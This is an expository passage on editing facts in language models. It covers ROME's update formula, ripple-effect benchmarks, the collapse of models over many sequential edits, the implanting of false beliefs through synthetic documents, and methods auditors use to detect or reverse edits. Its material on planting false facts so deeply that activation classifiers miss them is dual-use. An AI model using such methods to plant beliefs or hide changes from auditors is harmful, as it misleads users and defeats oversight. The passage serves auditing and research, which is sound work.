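ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes W, the grid of weights that turns the responses of a feed-forward block's neurons into the block's output. ROME treats W as a memory in which a key is a pattern of responses across all the neurons and a value is the output W returns for that pattern. These are different from the key and value of a single neuron.

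Suppose someone wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME needs three quantities:

- The key k\* is the pattern of neuron responses at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over about 50 short random texts placed before the name.
- The value v\* is the output the block would have to give at that token for the network to answer "Rome". The program searches for it step by step, with a penalty for changing how the network continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
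- The key covariance C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly each neuron usually responds and which neurons tend to respond together.

The new weights are

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Wk\* is the block's current output, so v\* − Wk\* is the correction it needs. C⁻¹k\* directs the change towards response patterns that are rare in ordinary text, to disturb other outputs as little as possible. The division scales the change so that the key k\* gets the full correction.

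A block with two neurons and a single output number shows the effect. Let W be (2, 0) and k\* be (1, 1), so the output is 2, and suppose it should be 5. In ordinary text the two neurons respond independently, with average squared responses of 9 and 1. C⁻¹k\* is then (1/9, 1), and Λ is 3 / (10/9) = 2.7. The new W is (2.3, 2.7), which gives 5 for k\*. The weight rises by only 0.3 for the neuron that is more active in ordinary text and by 2.7 for the other.

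Every other key k receives a share of the same correction:

share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

If the share for "Tokyo Tower" is 0.1, that name gets a tenth of the push towards Rome. The formula doesn't refer to countries or routes, so whether the edit reaches another fact depends on how the network represents that fact. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes unwanted side effects to closeness in the model's internal space, which can differ from what people consider related.

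### What should change and what should not

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, its country should change to Italy, and directions to it from the Louvre should lead out of France. Its height and the locations of other towers should stay the same.

Meng and colleagues tested the last of these requirements on neighbouring subjects that shared the original answer, such as other things in Paris when the edit concerns the Eiffel Tower. Before any edit, GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the new false one for 83 percent of these prompts. This fell to 79 percent after a ROME edit and to 10 percent after ordinary further training on the new fact. In another test, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. Some rival methods also changed the model's answer for the physicist Robert Millikan to medicine, but ROME did not.

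Two benchmarks from 2023 tested the facts that should change after an edit. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that combine two to four facts. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3 percent of the edited facts but answered only 7.4 percent of the combined questions correctly. Before the edits, it had answered 40.5 percent correctly, based on the original facts.

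The edited model usually failed because it did not combine the facts. In 84.6 percent of cases it could recall every fact that the question required. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its score to 19.9 percent, still about half its score with the same prompting before the edits.

The benchmark was itself inconsistent. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of the 3,000 cases researchers normally used, an edit from another case made the expected answer wrong. This matters when a method stores all the edits together, but the figures above come from tests that applied each case's edits separately. Zhong and colleagues later corrected the set.

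*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a broader test with 4,000 edits. A ripple effect is a change in other answers that should follow logically from an edited fact. For each of 54 relations, the researchers listed by hand which other relations depend on it and wrote a rule for working out the new answer. Changing someone's mother, for instance, affects that person's siblings, aunts and uncles. A rule base already contains dependencies of this kind.

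The scores include only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged 38 to 66 percent. ROME's score on the logical consequences of edits to GPT-J was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen facts but 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on those. The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL kept only 37.6 percent of such facts about the edited subject, on average across the three sets of edits.

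When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in a seven-billion-weight LLaMA model, the old answer had survived in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, the model gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or a non-answer such as "unknown". An auditor who looked only for leftovers of the old fact would miss most of these failures. RippleEdits also tests only facts close to the edit, so it would not detect that an edit to the capital of France had changed the population of Poland.

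### Why the consequences do not follow

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and its extension MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. They trained a mask to undo 3,000 different edits. The mask is a fixed list of positions in the edited grid where the weight is set to zero. For 68 to 82 percent of edits it had not been trained on, depending on the method and the model, the mask made the original answer more probable than the new one. It typically set 10 percent of the weights or less to zero.

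On their account, the edited block produces an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so heavily that they fail to retrieve the original fact. A question that doesn't trigger the signal can still produce the answer "Paris". This would explain why related answers don't change with the edit. The original fact would remain in the model, much like the old rule left behind in DISPLAN. However, the unseen edits used the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask might work less well on other kinds of fact.

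A model gets the consequences of a new fact right more often if the fact stays outside the weights. In RippleEdits, putting "Imagine that …" and the new fact at the start of the prompt gave the best results. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which keeps a list of edits, splits a question into steps and compares the model's answer at each step with the list. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead uses logical rules to carry each edit to related facts. The rules make the dependencies between facts explicit again, but only those they cover.

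### Thousands of edits

Adding a rule to a knowledge base leaves the text of the other rules intact, but every ROME edit changes the same weight matrix, so a later edit can shift the output for an earlier key. Suppose each later edit shifts the output for the Eiffel Tower's key by only a thousandth of its own correction. If all the shifts were in the same direction, 10,000 edits could add up to ten times a single correction.

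Researchers have found that models lose both earlier edits and general abilities over long sequences of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of general abilities to repeated edits gradually distorting the dominant directions of the weight grids, the patterns that contribute most to their output. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that several of the more durable methods share a normalisation step that limits the size of successive changes and keeps them nearly at right angles to one another. Removing that step made performance collapse immediately.

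How many edits a model can take depends heavily on the editing method and the test. *HiEdit* (2026) describes a method that chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples, the edited model still gave correct answers after 20,000 edits, by which point models edited with rival methods had often lost earlier edits or produced broken text. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether models could use the edited facts when following instructions. With the paper's own method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3 percent after 20 successive edits and 59.2 percent after 40.

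It also matters whether edits are made one at a time or all together. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that leading methods deteriorated over 10,000 sequential edits, while making all the edits in one batch remained effective. It proposes a sequential method that gives the same result after each step as making all the edits so far in one batch. Someone without such a method could keep the original weights and a list of the edits, and apply the whole list to those weights in one batch whenever an edit is added.

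### Tests closer to ordinary use

Many reported success rates for single edits also depend on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), ROME's success rate on one set of questions fell from 95.5 percent under the usual scoring to 58.5 percent under an evaluation meant to reflect real use, even though each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) took edited statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and asked the edited model whether they were true or false. Accuracy was well below the usual success score, so a model can complete a sentence with the new fact and then label the same sentence false.

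Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deeply models absorb an implanted fact. They measured whether a model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and has activations for it that resemble those for true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods: a persuasive prompt, weight editing with AlphaEdit, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

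One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the edited models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In such tests, models with weight edits mostly failed to use the implanted facts. Prompted models used them but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on the documents usually used and defended them, even after four rounds of argument with another model or a warning that their training had included something false.

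The comparison does not isolate the effect of changing weights directly, because the documents described a whole world in which the fact was true, with supporting evidence and consequences, while AlphaEdit received the same description as a series of one-sentence edits. The document method probably works partly because the documents spell out many of the connections. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) also found that introducing new knowledge through stories helped, and the models lost only a little of that knowledge over five successive batches.

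Plausibility also mattered. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law remained fragile even after document training. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's activations. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted through document training. If a developer implants a fact well, an auditor may therefore be unable to recognise it as implanted.

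### Finding edits that nobody recorded

An auditor may receive a model without any list of changes. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that use a model's activations and output probabilities to tell whether someone has edited a particular fact. The auditor has to choose which fact to test, so the classifiers would help find an edited fact about the Eiffel Tower only if the auditor already suspected that fact.

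In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only the edited weights to recover the new answer that an edit had inserted. They put 600 edited grids into the model one at a time, gave it the same meaningless input each time, and trained some of its other weights to output that answer. On edits outside the training set, the method recovered the answer 99 percent of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. For the example edit, it would output "Rome", which narrows the search but does not show that the edit was about the tower.

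The researchers also reversed edits without knowing what they were. A grid of weights can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. A ROME edit adds one such pattern, which tends to be strong, so removing the strongest few may remove the edit.

| Model | Strongest patterns removed | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% |
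| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 62.9% |

These are the best results for each model. In most of the experiments, each grid contained a single edit, and the newer models were harder to restore.

An old copy of the weights makes the search much easier. For a ROME edit, subtracting the old W from the new one leaves Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Multiplying this by C cancels C⁻¹ and gives Λk\*ᵀ, which reveals the direction of the key k\*. In the two-neuron example, the difference is (0.3, 2.7), and multiplying by C gives (2.7, 2.7), which has the same direction as k\*. The auditor can then compute the keys of many names and look for the closest match. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to recover the subjects of many MEMIT edits made at once. It presents the method as an attack, because editing a model to remove private information may reveal whom the information was about.

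Rounding can also leave traces of a change. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) notes that when someone rescales a row of weights and rounds it again, the numbers show a pattern like that of an image compressed twice. This pattern would show that the row had changed, but not which answers had changed with it.

### When the right consequences are unclear

All these tests rely on someone knowing what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the correct consequences are often undefined. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, Canadian or some other nationality, and the edit does not determine which. The Eiffel Tower edit has the same problem, because it does not specify how the tower came to be in Rome.

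| Question | If someone moved the tower to Rome | If the builders put it in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy |
| Where did it stand in 1900? | Paris | Rome |
| What is on its site in Paris? | An empty space or something newer | Unknown |
| Where is Tokyo Tower? | Tokyo | Tokyo |

A benchmark can fairly test only the first and last rows, because the other two require more information than the edit contains. Hase and colleagues add that a sensible response to an edit depends on its source and the strength of the evidence, but an edit usually indicates neither. It is also unclear whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. If it is more like a database of what many authors wrote, its developers are responsible for keeping it consistent.

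To get a test with definite answers, the researchers built an artificial world in which some facts made others more likely. A person's place of education, for example, affected their probable occupation. They trained a small transformer with 83 million weights on sentences about this world and used a statistical model to calculate what each edit should imply:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation given school) × P(school)

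Suppose 60 percent of one school's graduates become architects, compared with 10 percent of another's. If an edit makes it 95 percent likely that someone attended the first school and 5 percent likely that they attended the second, the probability that they are an architect should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

The transformer learned every edited fact, but when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, it gave the right new answer only 1 percent of the time. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. But vague benchmarks cannot be the only cause of the failure, because the right answers in this test were known exactly.

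Philosophers have studied the underlying problem as belief revision. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known theory in 1985. It says that when an agent with logically consistent beliefs learns something that contradicts them, the agent should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and that nothing is in two cities at once, has to give up one of these beliefs on learning that the tower is in Rome. Giving up the first seems better, since the second supports many other conclusions. But no general method for making such choices is agreed on, and the theory treats each belief as either held or not held. Bayesian theories, like the calculation about architects, allow for degrees of belief but require probabilities that nobody has for most facts.

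Expert systems did not solve this problem either, because a person had to decide which of two conflicting rules to change. But once the person had decided, the rules determined every consequence, and anyone who disagreed with a consequence could trace it to the rule that produced it.

### Maintaining an edited model

Several of the older practices work on a language model with little change. Developers can keep the earlier weights, record each edit's purpose and the source of the new fact, and rerun stored questions after every change, as EMYCIN did with its cases. They can also list dependent facts, as Cohen and colleagues did, and decide in advance whether an edit means that the tower has moved to Rome or that it was always there. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a system with some of these safeguards, in which a language model proposes changes to a copy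 of its weights and writes a short reason for each step. The model can run the old and new versions on the same problems, and the edit is tested on reserved problems before the model submits or withdraws it.

None of this gives developers a safe way to skip a check. KB-Reducer could leave the label of Staff unchanged because no chain of rules connected it to the change, but in a network, editing a grid could change any answer that uses it, and almost every answer does.

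RippleEdits has about 25 questions per edit, so 10,000 edits would need 250,000 questions. If the developers made the edits one at a time and repeated all the earlier questions after each, they would ask about 1.25 billion. Checking after every hundred edits would reduce this to about 13 million, but a harmful edit could go unnoticed until the end of its batch, and the developers would have to work out which of the hundred had caused the damage.
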